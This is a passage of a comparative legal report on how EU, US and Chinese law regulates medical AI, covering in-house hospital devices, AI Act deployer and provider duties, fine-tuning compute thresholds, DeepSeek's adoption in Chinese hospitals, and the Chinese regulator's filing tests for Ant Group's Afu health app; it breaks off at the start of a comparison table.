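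The exemption also applies only within a single legal entity. Hospitals that belong to the same entity can share an in-house device, but two legally separate institutions may not be able to, even if they are in the same building. A hospital can give an outside hospital a written protocol for building the assistant, because a protocol is not a device, but it cannot share the assistant itself. The exemption does not cover apps that patients use at home, so a European hospital could not rely on it to build its own version of UpDoc.

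*IDM on Heise*, a 2026 company blog post by Weiss, reports that IDM's speech-recognition system was in use at UKE, four other university hospitals, more than 30 further clinics and over 200 outpatient facilities. A medical device supplied that widely could not be an in-house device. IDM is seeking certification under ISO 13485, the quality-system standard, which it says not every hospital can achieve on its own. The certificate would cover how the company works, but any product with a medical purpose would still need its own CE marking.

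### Why building can bring fewer duties than buying

A hospital that buys a high-risk AI device has duties as a deployer under Article 26 of the AI Act, which begin in August 2028 for medical devices. It must follow the instructions for use and assign trained people to oversee the system. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell staff and their representatives before using the system at work. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

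A hospital that builds the same device does not normally take on these duties, or the maker's duties for high-risk AI, because an AI device is normally high-risk only if a notified body has to assess it, and no notified body assesses in-house devices. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), also known as MDCG 2025-6, therefore lists in-house devices as not meeting the test for high-risk medical AI. Article 26 would require a ward to keep its logs if it bought Prof. Valmed, but not if its hospital had built a rival device.

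The MDR still requires the hospital to manage risks and learn from errors. But the AI Act's specific rules on logs, human oversight and bias would not apply to the in-house assistant, even though the hospital probably has less experience making software than a company it might have bought from.

The hospital loses this advantage if it loses the exemption, for example by letting a legally separate clinic use the insulin assistant. The hospital then becomes an ordinary manufacturer, a notified body must assess the assistant because it informs treatment, and the assistant becomes a high-risk system.

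A hospital can also create a high-risk system when no notified body is involved, because Annex III of the AI Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a sensitive use. If the hypothetical hospital rented a general chatbot and set it up to rank people arriving in its emergency department, Article 25(1)(c) would make the hospital the system's provider. That article covers anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system already on the market, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. From December 2027, the hospital would have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system complies with the Act.

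A hospital that built the triage system from downloaded weights would also be the provider, and would be so from the beginning, because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name. Alibaba released only a model, not a finished triage system or a chatbot whose purpose the hospital could change. Being the provider from the beginning, rather than becoming one by changing a system's purpose, affects what help the hospital can demand from the company that made the original.

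### What the original provider can rule out

When Article 25(1)(c) makes the hospital the provider of the triage system, the chatbot's original provider is no longer responsible for that system under the Act. Article 25(2) still requires the original provider to help the hospital, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

Some well-known terms of use restrict medical uses without clearly banning high-risk use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A hospital could satisfy that condition with its own doctors, so the wording reads more like permission with a safeguard than a ban on high-risk use. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine, and a licensed hospital can comply with that too.

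A 2024 version of Google's terms for developers using its Gemini models went further, ruling out use in clinical practice and any use that needed a medical device regulator's approval. Emergency triage is clinical practice, so the hospital would have been breaking its contract, and Google would have had a good argument that it owed the hospital no help. Terms like these change often, so a hospital should keep a copy of the version it accepted.

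A provider's marketing could weaken such a ban. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, and a company that recruits hospitals as customers would find it harder to show that it had "clearly" excluded high-risk medical uses. The law is unclear about how specific the exclusion has to be, and no court has settled the question.

Qwen3's licence, Apache 2.0, does not restrict medical use. But a hospital like Saint-Luc has no right to Alibaba's help under Article 25(2), because that article concerns the provider of an existing AI system and the hospital took only a model. The Act also requires a written agreement between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. That requirement might apply instead, but it is hard to enforce against a company that only published a file. Other downloadable models have stricter licences. *FHIR and open-weight LLMs on-premise*, a page from the Italian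 software company noze, points out that Google's medical model MedGemma has its own terms and that fine-tuned versions inherit the terms of the model they came from.

### How much training makes a new model

A hospital may go further than Saint-Luc and fine-tune a model on its own letters and records. This could make it the provider of a new model, with the documentation duties of a company like OpenAI. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act doesn't settle when this happens, and that the European Commission tried to fill the gap with guidelines in July 2025. Under these, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission measures this by computing power, and according to its *General FAQ*, the modification has to use more than one-third of the computation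 used to train the original.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is a good example because Meta published the figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training it took about 3.8×10^25 arithmetic operations. One-third of that is about 1.3×10^25.

Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. If a hospital fine-tunes the whole model on a billion tokens, which is about 750 million English words, the computation is:

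6 × (4.05×10^11 parameters) × (10^9 tokens) ≈ 2.4×10^21 operations

That is about one five-thousandth of the threshold. To reach it, the hospital would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. An eight-chip server like Saint-Luc's, running at 40% of its top speed, could do the arithmetic for the billion tokens in about nine days, but would need more than a century to reach the threshold. In practice, the server doesn't have enough memory to fine-tune all of a model this large.

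More data would not change the result for this model. Weiss mentions training on 7 million de-identified patient records. At a generous 10,000 tokens per record, that would be 70 billion tokens, and fine-tuning Llama on all of them would use about one seventy-fifth of the threshold.

The margin can be much smaller when nobody outside the provider knows how much computation the original model took. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier who can't find out or estimate the figure should use a limit of one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for others. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 70 billion tokens would take 2.9×10^22 operations, just under the lower limit. A single hospital is unlikely to use that much computation, but a company that pools records from many hospitals might.

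Below the threshold, Meta keeps the duties for Llama, and the hospital that fine-tunes it is responsible only for its assistant. This is the usual division between model and system, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes.

This is a reasonable way to spare hospitals paperwork meant for large AI companies, but computation is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. Training on a billion tokens of adult medical records might make the model better at writing discharge letters and worse at working out children's doses. Meta's documents would describe the model before that change, and the hospital wouldn't have to write new ones. If the assistant were an in-house device, the AI Act's documentation rules for high-risk systems wouldn't apply either. The hospital's file under the MDR would then be the only document that had to cover the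 dosing problem.

### The same hospital in the United States

American device law has no close equivalent of Article 5(5). Software that a hospital writes for itself can be a device if it has a medical purpose. A tool for doctors can be exempt from device regulation if it meets the four conditions of the decision-support exemption. An assistant that summarises records and shows its sources might meet them. The insulin assistant might not, because it analyses a series of glucose readings.

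The FDA also has a long-standing policy of not regarding licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they create or alter software solely for their professional practice and don't promote it to others. Colleagues in the same group practice may use the software too. The policy seems to be meant for doctors with small projects, and it is unclear how far it covers a hospital chain whose engineers run one assistant for thousands of staff. An American hospital can therefore be much less sure of its position than a European one, though it has less paperwork if the policy covers it.

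A separate federal rule applies to the hospital as a deployer, whether or not its software is a device. Section 92.210 of eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) prohibits organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The prohibition took effect in July 2024, and the other two duties on 1 May 2025.

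The definition covers anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* that this includes paper flowcharts for triage. If American doctors used a copy of Saint-Luc's assistant for clinical decisions, it would be easy to identify because its software gives the model every patient's age and sex. The hospital could test it by submitting the same case several times and changing only those details, as researchers did with ChatGPT Health.

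Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions on gender identity in the same set of rules. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the provisions struck down, and section 92.210 is not among them.

A change in July 2026 could matter more. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended liability for "disparate impact" under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice unintentionally harms one group more than others. HHS will still consider statistical differences as evidence, but only of intentional discrimination.

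LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* stresses that the change is limited to Title VI. Section 92.210 implements a different law, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may now read "discriminate" more narrowly there too. HHS's announcement does not mention section 92.210. The bans on age, sex and disability discrimination come from other statutes, and the July rule does not affect them.

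The narrower reading would matter a great deal for language models, because their errors rarely result from anyone's intent to discriminate. If an assistant underestimated pain in Black patients because of patterns in its training data, HHS might not treat the resulting harm as illegal discrimination, though the hospital would still have to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk if the tool used race as an input. The duty also falls only on organisations that receive federal health funding, so a model provider without such funding has no obligation under the rule to help the hospital investigate. The rule also concerns unequal treatment rather than accuracy, so a hospital would not be breaking it if its assistant recommended too much insulin for every patient.

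## DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Hundreds of hospitals in China downloaded and installed a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek within weeks of its release in early 2025. Anyone can download the model, adapt it and use it commercially for free. Many of these hospitals use it to help with diagnosis and treatment, but Chinese device law may not cover it, because the law's test for AI software depends heavily on where the data come from.

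### Three weeks from release to the first hospital

DeepSeek-R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, became available on 20 January 2025. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals for announcements about it. The first came from the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University on 10 February. Within a month, 33 hospitals had a total of 37 installations, and by late June, 48 hospitals had 58.

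Those are only the most prestigious hospitals. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) put the national figure at 300 or more by early March. The announcements collected by Jiang and colleagues list these uses, and one installation can have several:

| Use | Installations (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Helping with diagnosis | 35 |
| Writing clinical notes | 29 |
| Coordinating appointments | 28 |
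| Recommending treatment or drugs | 23 |
| Hospital administration | 13 |
| Helping patients keep to their treatment | 8 |
| Educating patients | 6 |

At least 37 of the 58 installations run on the hospital's own private system, and the other announcements don't specify where the model runs. One attraction of a private system is that patient data stays inside the hospital. *DeepSeek reshaping healthcare in China's tertiary hospitals* (2025) reports that Huashan Hospital in Shanghai tested both the full model and a smaller version to find an affordable set-up that kept data on its internal network. The company that trained the model can't change a copy on a hospital's server, as is also true of Saint-Luc's copy of Qwen.

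The count by Jiang and colleagues stops in June 2025 and shows what hospitals announced, not how often doctors used the software. More recent reporting is mostly about companies selling their own medical models. Xinhua's *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* (2026) reports that one of these companies, Shukun, has over a hundred applications on its platform and has placed AI "digital doctors" in two hospitals this year.

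### Whether it was too fast

In 2025 Zeng, Qin, Sheng and Wong published a commentary in JAMA asking whether Chinese hospitals had adopted DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". The Star reported their warning that the model tends to produce "plausible but factually incorrect outputs". Shen's original version of that report, *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*, adds that they were also worried about doctors relying on the model too much, and about extra work for clinicians when time is short. Doctors who check every answer are less likely to miss an invented fact, but they lose time in an emergency.

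The dates support the commentary. Jiang and colleagues found that the first study of DeepSeek's performance in health care appeared on 28 February 2025, and only one more came out before April. Most of the hospitals that announced an installation by early March therefore had no published evidence to rely on. They could have run their own tests, but only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mention an assessment before launch. Thirteen give results, five discuss risks, and none explains how the hospital tested DeepSeek.

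Hospitals that published results reported 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, while independent studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with a known answer found 62% to 89%. The hospitals may have used easier cases, or cases close to their own specialty. None of the independent studies tested a hospital's actual installation, and their median size was only 21 cases. A model that gets 19 of 21 cases right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

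The hospitals' speed can be partly defended. China has long been short of medical resources, and some tests may have gone unpublished. A model that books appointments or drafts notes also needs less evidence before it is used than one that recommends drugs. The criticism that hospitals moved too fast seems fair for diagnosis and treatment, but much less so for other uses. Chen and Miao's *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) is more enthusiastic and cites a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up, but efficiency measures staff time rather than patients' health.

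Registration as a medical device would have forced someone to produce the missing evidence, but DeepSeek entered hospitals as a general-purpose model. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* points out that earlier medical AI mostly reached hospitals inside medical devices, such as diagnostic systems.

### The NMPA's test for AI software

In July 2021, the NMPA, China's medical device regulator, published Announcement No. 47, its guideline for classifying AI medical software. Officials and companies use it to decide whether a program is a medical device and, if so, which risk class it belongs to.

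*Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence Medical Software Products* (Mok, 2021) summarises the definition of AI medical software, which starts with the data. The software works on "medical device data", meaning objective data that a medical device generates for medical use, such as CT scans and heart traces. Data from ordinary equipment can qualify in special circumstances, for example a photograph of a rash taken with a normal camera for diagnosis. A patient's description of their symptoms and the written conclusion of an examination report do not qualify.

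Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025) explains that the software's core function must also be to manage, measure, model, calculate or analyse device data for a medical purpose. Software that works on device data and has such a function is a medical device. A program that counted scans for billing would not qualify, because billing is not a medical purpose.

The class then depends on how mature the algorithm is and whether the software supports decisions. *AI Medical Devices and SaMDs* (Xu and Li, 2021) explains that an algorithm has low maturity if no product on the market uses it, or if nobody has established its safety and effectiveness. Low-maturity software is in Class III if it supports decisions, for instance by identifying a lesion, guiding medication or planning treatment. If it only processes or measures data for a doctor's reference, it is in Class II. For mature algorithms,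 officials use the NMPA's general device catalogue, which also divides software between Classes II and III.

The NMPA's 2019 review points for deep-learning software define "supports decisions" broadly, as helping medical staff make clinical decisions by offering suggestions about diagnosis or treatment. Sharpening an image or measuring a structure does not count.

### One nodule, as an image and as a sentence

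InferRead CT Lung, made by a Beijing company, finds nodules of 4 mm or more on chest scans and analyses their features. Its certificate, which the Beijing municipal government has reproduced, restricts its use to trained physicians and doesn't allow it to be the sole basis for a clinical decision. Despite these limits, China puts it in Class III, the highest class. A similar instruction may have helped Prof. Valmed stay out of the highest class in Europe.

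Now suppose a radiologist reads the same scan without software and writes "12 mm nodule, right upper lobe, irregular edge". A lung specialist gives DeepSeek that sentence with the patient's age and smoking history, and asks what to do next. DeepSeek recommends another scan in a year. If the nodule is cancer, a patient who follows that advice could lose the chance of a cure. But under the 2021 guideline, the model is probably not a medical device, because it has processed only a written conclusion and a patient's history.

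The table applies the test to some other tasks a hospital might give its software.

| Task | What the software processes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding nodules on a scan | Images | Class III |
| Measuring a nodule that a doctor has marked | Images | Class II, if the algorithm is not yet mature |
| Recommending an insulin dose from a glucose sensor | Sensor readings | Class III |
| Suggesting a diagnosis from a patient's complaints | The patient's words | Not a device |
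| Recommending a drug from a record full of lab values | Text and numbers | Unclear |
| Booking an appointment | Names and times | Not a device |

The rule made more sense in 2021 than it does now. A specialist had already interpreted the image by the time software processed the report, and most software that handled medical text was little more than a searchable textbook. Image software could also fail in ways a doctor wouldn't notice, for instance on scans from an unfamiliar machine. A language model can produce a diagnosis and a prescription from the same report, and its mistakes can be just as hard to spot.

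The unclear row in the table probably describes many hospital assistants. A potassium level is objective data from a laboratory analyser, even if DeepSeek reads it as a line of text. Under the 2019 review points, software counts as working on device data even if it combines those data with other information, so a regulator could treat an assistant that weighs lab values along with the doctor's notes as a medical device. The hospital could respond that the assistant's core function is to handle text. The definitions allow both readings, and a hospital can change whether the assistant counts as a device by connecting the model to one more system.

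The American exemption for decision-support software makes a similar distinction, but unlike the Chinese guideline, it covers software that reads text only if the doctor can review the basis for the software's advice.

Regulators could also ignore the source of the data. APACMed's *基于 IMDRF 视角下的中国医疗器械软件分类的政策建议* (2022), a paper from the medical technology industry's association for the Asia-Pacific region, presents the scheme of an international forum of device regulators. That scheme ranks software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software contributes to the decision:

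| Patient's condition | Diagnoses or treats | Drives the next step | Informs the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

On this scale, IV is the highest risk. DeepSeek's advice on a possible cancer would get the same rank whether it was based on the scan or on the radiologist's sentence.

Under the Chinese test, a language model that recommends treatment is likely to fall either in the highest device class or in none, because its algorithm is new and it supports decisions. A company needs a full NMPA review for a model that analyses scans, but a hospital may not need any device review for one that analyses reports. Developers therefore have a strong reason to stick to text. Chambers describes a milder version of this behaviour: companies present their products as merely assistive because Class III approval takes longer.

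### Later rules

The rules that have appeared since 2021 mostly concern products that are already devices. In April 2025 the NMPA asked for comments on a revision of its general classification rules. China's first national standard on AI devices followed in July 2026. It covers terminology and takes effect in August 2027, according to Cisema's *China Releases First National Standard for Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices*. On 10 November 2026 the NMPA's inspection centre published a guide to inspecting AI devices, for inspectors and the companies that hold the registrations. The guide covers standalone AI software and AI components of other devices, but it wouldn't apply to a hospital's DeepSeek installation if that installation isn't a device.

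Medical large models may now have their own rules. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that the NMPA had issued new ones, but it didn't name them or describe any change to the 2021 test. Specialists have treated classification as an open question. *Technical Exploration of Classification Management for Medical AI Large Models*, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, proposes ways to decide whether a medical large model is a device and, if so, which class it should be in.

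### Products built on large models

A company registering an AI device follows the NMPA's 2022 review guideline. According to Chambers, its submission must include a description of the algorithm, the sources and quality control of its training data, a risk assessment and, unless the product is exempt, a clinical evaluation. The evaluation can use a clinical trial or published literature. The product's instructions must include basic information about the algorithm, and a "black-box" model needs extra warnings and limits on its use.

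The guideline also requires the company to switch off any function that lets the software keep learning from new patients, or use it only for research, unless the NMPA has approved the function separately. Before doctors use a version updated through such learning, the company must test it and, where the rules require, apply to change the registration.

These rules fit a company that trained its own algorithm. A device maker that built on DeepSeek could describe the model's structure and freeze the version, but it couldn't trace the training data, much as a European device maker can't show a notified body OpenAI's data. China already has something like the file the FDA has proposed. Chambers reports that a company can submit a master file of its core algorithm materials once and authorise several product applications to refer to it. DeepSeek, like other developers of free models, would have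 little reason to file one.

The NMPA had approved more than 110 standalone Class III products based on deep learning by October 2025, according to Xinhua. They handle nine types of data, including CT scans, X-rays and photographs of the retina. In July 2026 Xinhua described a program from United Imaging Intelligence as the first device based on a medical large model to enter the NMPA's special review channel for innovative devices. The program looks for several diseases on chest CT scans, and reading images would make it a device whatever kind of model it used. Entering the channel is not approval, so it shows little about how much evidence the NMPA will accept.

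The government wants more such products. *2025年人工智能医疗器械创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), a guide for companies applying to a national innovation programme, invites diagnostic products, surgical robots and patient monitors that incorporate large models. For diagnostic products, the company must own the intellectual property in the core technology of its algorithm. An applicant whose core algorithm is a copy of DeepSeek could have trouble meeting this requirement. The NMPA's July 2025 measures to support high-end devices also cover AI. At a meeting in October 2026, the NMPA promised to help priority fields advance first and to involve its reviewers earlier in development.

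The head of one pathology company told Xinhua that hospitals prefer certified products for routine use, which gives registration commercial value. But Chambers reported in August 2026 that China's public insurance did not pay for any AI healthcare product, so a hospital that chooses a registered program over a free download must pay for it from its own budget.

### What the health authorities require of hospitals

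If the software isn't a device, most of the remaining rules come from the National Health Commission and concern the hospital and its doctors. The firmest, found in trial rules on online care, prohibits AI from treating patients in a doctor's place or issuing prescriptions. Chambers describes the ban as a general principle of Chinese healthcare AI, under which a qualified professional must make the final decision and software may not generate prescriptions automatically or use a doctor's name falsely. These rules would prohibit Doctronic's plan in Utah to renew prescriptions without a physician's prior approval.

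The ban works best where the AI would otherwise act alone. It does much less when a doctor who sees eighty patients in a day accepts whatever DeepSeek suggests. The doctor has formally made the decision, so accepting the suggestion without thinking about the case doesn't break the ban. Only one of the 48 hospitals that Jiang and colleagues found had announced a rule making the physician finally accountable. The others may well take that for granted, but stating who is responsible wouldn't show whether the advice was any good.

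Hospitals are also supposed to track risks and harmful events and monitor their algorithms' performance. Chambers calls the requirements fragmented and notes that China has no dedicated system for monitoring AI outside device law. A national system collects reports of patient harm from registered devices, but a wrong answer from an unregistered assistant may never be reported outside the ward. An industry group has published an expert consensus on installing DeepSeek in hospitals, but it is only a recommendation. Among the 48 hospitals, Fudan University's children's hospital said it monitors DeepSeek's support for clinical decisions but gave no details.

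Patients may not find out that a doctor used AI. Doctors must tell them and get written consent before surgery that uses an AI system or an invasive examination that uses AI-assisted diagnosis. In most other cases, the only law that applies is the general privacy law, which concerns how the hospital uses patients' data.

Meanwhile, government policy is pushing hospitals to use more AI. In November 2024 the health authorities issued a reference list of 84 uses of AI, from reading scans to supporting decisions about particular diseases. The list doesn't exempt any product from registration. In November 2025 the National Health Commission and other agencies issued a policy on AI in health care with targets for 2030. By then, AI assistance should reach almost all primary care clinics, and larger hospitals should commonly use AI to read images and support clinical decisions. A hospital director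 can meet such a target by installing software, but it is much harder to show that the software's advice is correct. Jiang and colleagues think hospitals already feel pressure to adopt DeepSeek quickly to avoid looking backward.

Whether the software is a medical device also affects how a patient can sue. If a defective device causes harm, the patient can claim directly against the hospital, which can then recover the money from the maker. If the software is only an ordinary product, the hospital avoids an NMPA review and is generally not liable for a defect it didn't cause. The patient then has to sue the developer or seller, or prove that the doctor was at fault, which is the hardest part of a malpractice case according to Chambers.

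### Why the rules on generative AI stop short of the ward

China's internet regulator, the CAC, issued binding rules for generative AI with other agencies in 2023. The rules don't cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a hospital doesn't need a CAC filing if only its own staff can question DeepSeek.

The legal position changes if patients use the model themselves. Some hospitals' assistants help with appointments or answer patients' questions, and a chatbot on a hospital's WeChat account looks much like a public service. Chambers lists further standards for systems that deal directly with patients, including standards on the safety of answers and the labelling of AI-generated text. The public-service rules can therefore apply to a chatbot that tells patients which department to visit, but not to the more dangerous tool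 that recommends drugs to doctors.

Jiang and colleagues want to extend these rules to hospitals and to companies that adapt models, requiring them to validate a model, monitor its risks and publish the results. Hospitals need such duties, but the CAC seems the wrong authority to enforce them. Its expertise is in online content and data, but it would have to judge whether a hospital had adequately tested a model's drug recommendations. The National Health Commission already supervises hospitals and could require the same test before they use a model on their wards.

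DeepSeek has very few duties towards the hospitals that use its model. The CAC's rules apply to the chatbot that DeepSeek offers the public, but not to the copy of the model on a hospital's server. DeepSeek is not a device maker either, and the CAC's rules don't require it to give hospitals the kind of documents that EU law requires from model providers, though the EU also exempts many open-source models. Even its product liability is uncertain. Chambers explains that Chinese law defines a product mainly by whether it is meant for sale, so DeepSeek could argue that a model it gives away is not a product. A hospital that has adapted the model might then be the closest to a developer.

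A downloaded copy also keeps its faults until the hospital replaces it. If DeepSeek found that R1 sometimes confuses two units of measurement and fixed this in a later model, the older copies in hospitals would go on making the mistake. DeepSeek could publish a warning, but it has no list of everyone who downloaded R1, so it couldn't be sure of reaching them all. Each hospital would have to see the warning and replace its own copy, and only two of the 48 hospitals had announced any plan to update their model or its data.

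## A Chinese consumer health assistant: Ant Group's Afu

Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, offers its health assistant Afu to the public across China. The CAC's rules on generative AI therefore apply to Afu, but not to a hospital's internal copy of DeepSeek. The rules require tests before launch, which no American agency has required of ChatGPT Health, but few of the tests concern medicine.

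### What Afu does

Ant Group launched the app in June 2025 as AQ and gave it a new Chinese name late that year. When it announced the change, Ant described a tool called AI Clinic, which asks about symptoms much as a doctor would. The app also interprets photographs of rashes, medicine packets and test reports, and collects readings from devices made by Apple, Huawei, Omron and others.

Afu connects users who need a diagnosis to a network of 300,000 doctors for online consultations. Users can then book a hospital appointment, buy medicine and pay hospital bills with their public insurance certificate in the same app. Afu also has AI "doctor agents" that draw on the experience of more than 500 leading doctors and had answered over 27 million questions by the time of the announcement.

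Ant spent hundreds of millions of yuan advertising Afu in a single month, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Burn Cash to Try to Dominate AI Health Care* (2026). By September 2026 the app had 150 million users and was handling nearly 20 million health consultations a day, as 紫牛新闻's *蚂蚁阿福最新用户数达1.5亿* (2026) reports. The 150 million is a running total. Ant reported only 15 million monthly active users when it renamed the app, and it doesn't seem to have published a newer monthly figure. More than half of the users live in China's third-tier and smaller cities, according to 钛媒体's *阿福App国际版已在非洲地区上线*.

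In November Ant added video calls, in which the AI examines a minor complaint through the phone's camera and a human doctor can join to check its advice (凤凰网, *阿福用户已达1.5亿！蚂蚁CEO韩歆毅：AI更大价值是让人少生病、少生大病*, 2026). A reporter who tried it for a skin problem was asked for more details and then got "health management suggestions for reference" (Yicai Global, *Ant’s AI Health Management App to Offer Medical Suggestions via Videos*). Ant also showed a wristband and a ring that track heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, and the data is used in AI-written health reports (TechNode, *Ant Group unveils AI health ring and wristband under Afu brand*, 2026).

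The video calls run on LingSante, a medical model that Ant trained. Ant therefore both provides the model and operates the app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Health. Ant mentioned neither a CAC filing nor an NMPA registration when it announced the new name, but it did state that the app "does not provide medical diagnoses or replace professional doctors".

### Who counts as a provider

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Seven agencies issued them, led by the CAC. Neither the NMPA nor the National Health Commission was among the seven.

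The Interim Measures apply to providers, defined as people or companies that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Under Article 9, a provider is legally responsible, as a content producer, for what its service generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Article 4 also requires providers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable, but does not set a level of accuracy.

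Ant's position is simple because it supplies both the model and the app. Suppose instead that a pharmacy chain builds a health app that sends customers' questions to another company's model. The law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2023) concluded that a company that calls or repackages someone else's model may itself be offering a service to the public. The pharmacy would then be a provider, and the model's owner could be one too, because it offers the model through an interface and the answers reach the public. If the app tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of paracetamol, the customer could argue that both companies produced that answer.

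The CAC can therefore go directly to either company, unlike the device regulators. But the companies are responsible for content, and the drafters did not mainly have wrong doses in mind.

Under Article 23, a provider must obtain any licence that other laws require for its service. An app that is a medical device therefore needs an NMPA registration as well as a CAC filing. Article 23 doesn't include a way to determine whether an app is a medical device.

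### Filing and registration

Under Article 17, a service needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Regulators read this phrase broadly and don't limit it to social networks. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), a filing guide by Chinese compliance specialists, warns companies that almost any service that informs or interacts with the public can qualify.

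Two procedures have confusingly similar names. The algorithm filing is an online form that a company submits within ten working days of starting its service, according to Guangzhou's official guide to the procedures. The filing of the generative AI service itself, often called the large-model filing, is much more demanding and comes before launch. Here, "CAC filing" means the large-model filing.

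An applicant gives the provincial CAC office a safety assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and working test accounts. The provincial office tests the service and passes the file to the national CAC, which tests the service again and consults other agencies, such as the industry ministry and the police. The guide advises companies to allow about five months to prepare the data and the model before they apply.

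A company that uses a filed model without changing it can register with its local CAC office, which is a lighter procedure than filing. It doesn't need a safety assessment report, but it has to prove which model it uses and submit its own blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Registrations had nearly doubled from 481 eight months earlier, while filings had risen from 796, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

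The duties of the pharmacy chain and its model supplier would divide roughly like this:

| Duty | Model provider | Pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|
| Full filing with a safety assessment | Yes | Only if it retrains the model |
| Registration with the local CAC office | No | Yes |
| Lawful training data | Yes | Only for data it adds |
| Blocked keywords and test questions | Yes | Yes, its own |
| Showing users the model's name and number | For its own apps | Yes |
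| Responsibility for an illegal answer | Yes, if it counts as a provider | Yes |
| Warning the other company of a model update | Not specified | Not applicable |
| Clinical testing | Not required | Not required |

Under the filing guide, any fine-tuning or further training turns a registration case into a filing case. Most such changes would fall below the EU's computing threshold and create no new duties there. The Chinese rule is better suited to medicine, because a little training can greatly change a model's advice.

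Ant said in November 2023 that its general-purpose model, Bailing, had completed CAC filing. If LingSante is a retrained version of Bailing, as its Chinese name suggests, it would need its own filing under the guide's interpretation.

The filing system is weaker on updates. A provider has to amend its filing after a major change, and the guide treats failure to do so as a form of false filing. Yet the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists only one changed entry among the roughly 1,100 services filed earlier. Chinese companies update their models far more often than that, so presumably most updates don't count as major, or providers aren't reporting them. Either way, the pharmacy's customers could be getting advice from a model that behaves differently from the one the CAC tested, while the app still shows the same filing number.

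### What the tests cover

The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but an applicant that ignored it would have little chance of passing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, list its main concerns for AI that deals directly with patients as informing users, moderating content and making the model's training and output safe.

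"Safe" has a broad meaning here. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens the state or social order, followed by discrimination, commercial violations such as copying, and violations of personal rights. Only the last two of the 31 concern the quality of an answer. They apply to sensitive services, including medical information and psychological counselling, and cover seriously inaccurate content and content that has no serious error but doesn't help the user.

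So the standard does mention medical accuracy, but it may count for little in testing. A 2024 technical document, on which the standard builds, recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with as few as 20 for each of these two risks, or 2% of the bank in total. Assessors then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and the model passes if 90% of its answers are acceptable. In a draw of 1,000, about 20 questions would concern accuracy or helpfulness in sensitive services. A model could get all of them wrong and still pass, because the pass mark allows 100 bad answers.

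Neither the application form nor the pass mark requires anyone to measure how often a health app misses a heart attack. The CAC does know when an app is meant for medical use, because applicants state the intended setting on the form, which has a box for "medical information services". The standard also calls for protective measures that match the risk, so a sensible assessor would be stricter with a health app. Guangdong asks for at least 10,000 blocked keywords across 17 risks, but these can't catch a wrong dose, because a right answer and a wrong one use the same words.

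A device review starts from a particular medical task. If Ant registered the video function as a device for examining skin, it would have to state which conditions the function recognises and in which patients, and produce a clinical evaluation. Reviewers would want to know how many melanomas it missed compared with dermatologists, and whether it did worse on older phones. Zhang and colleagues note that each algorithm in an AI device needs its own validation throughout its life.

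| | CAC filing | NMPA device review |
|---|---|---|
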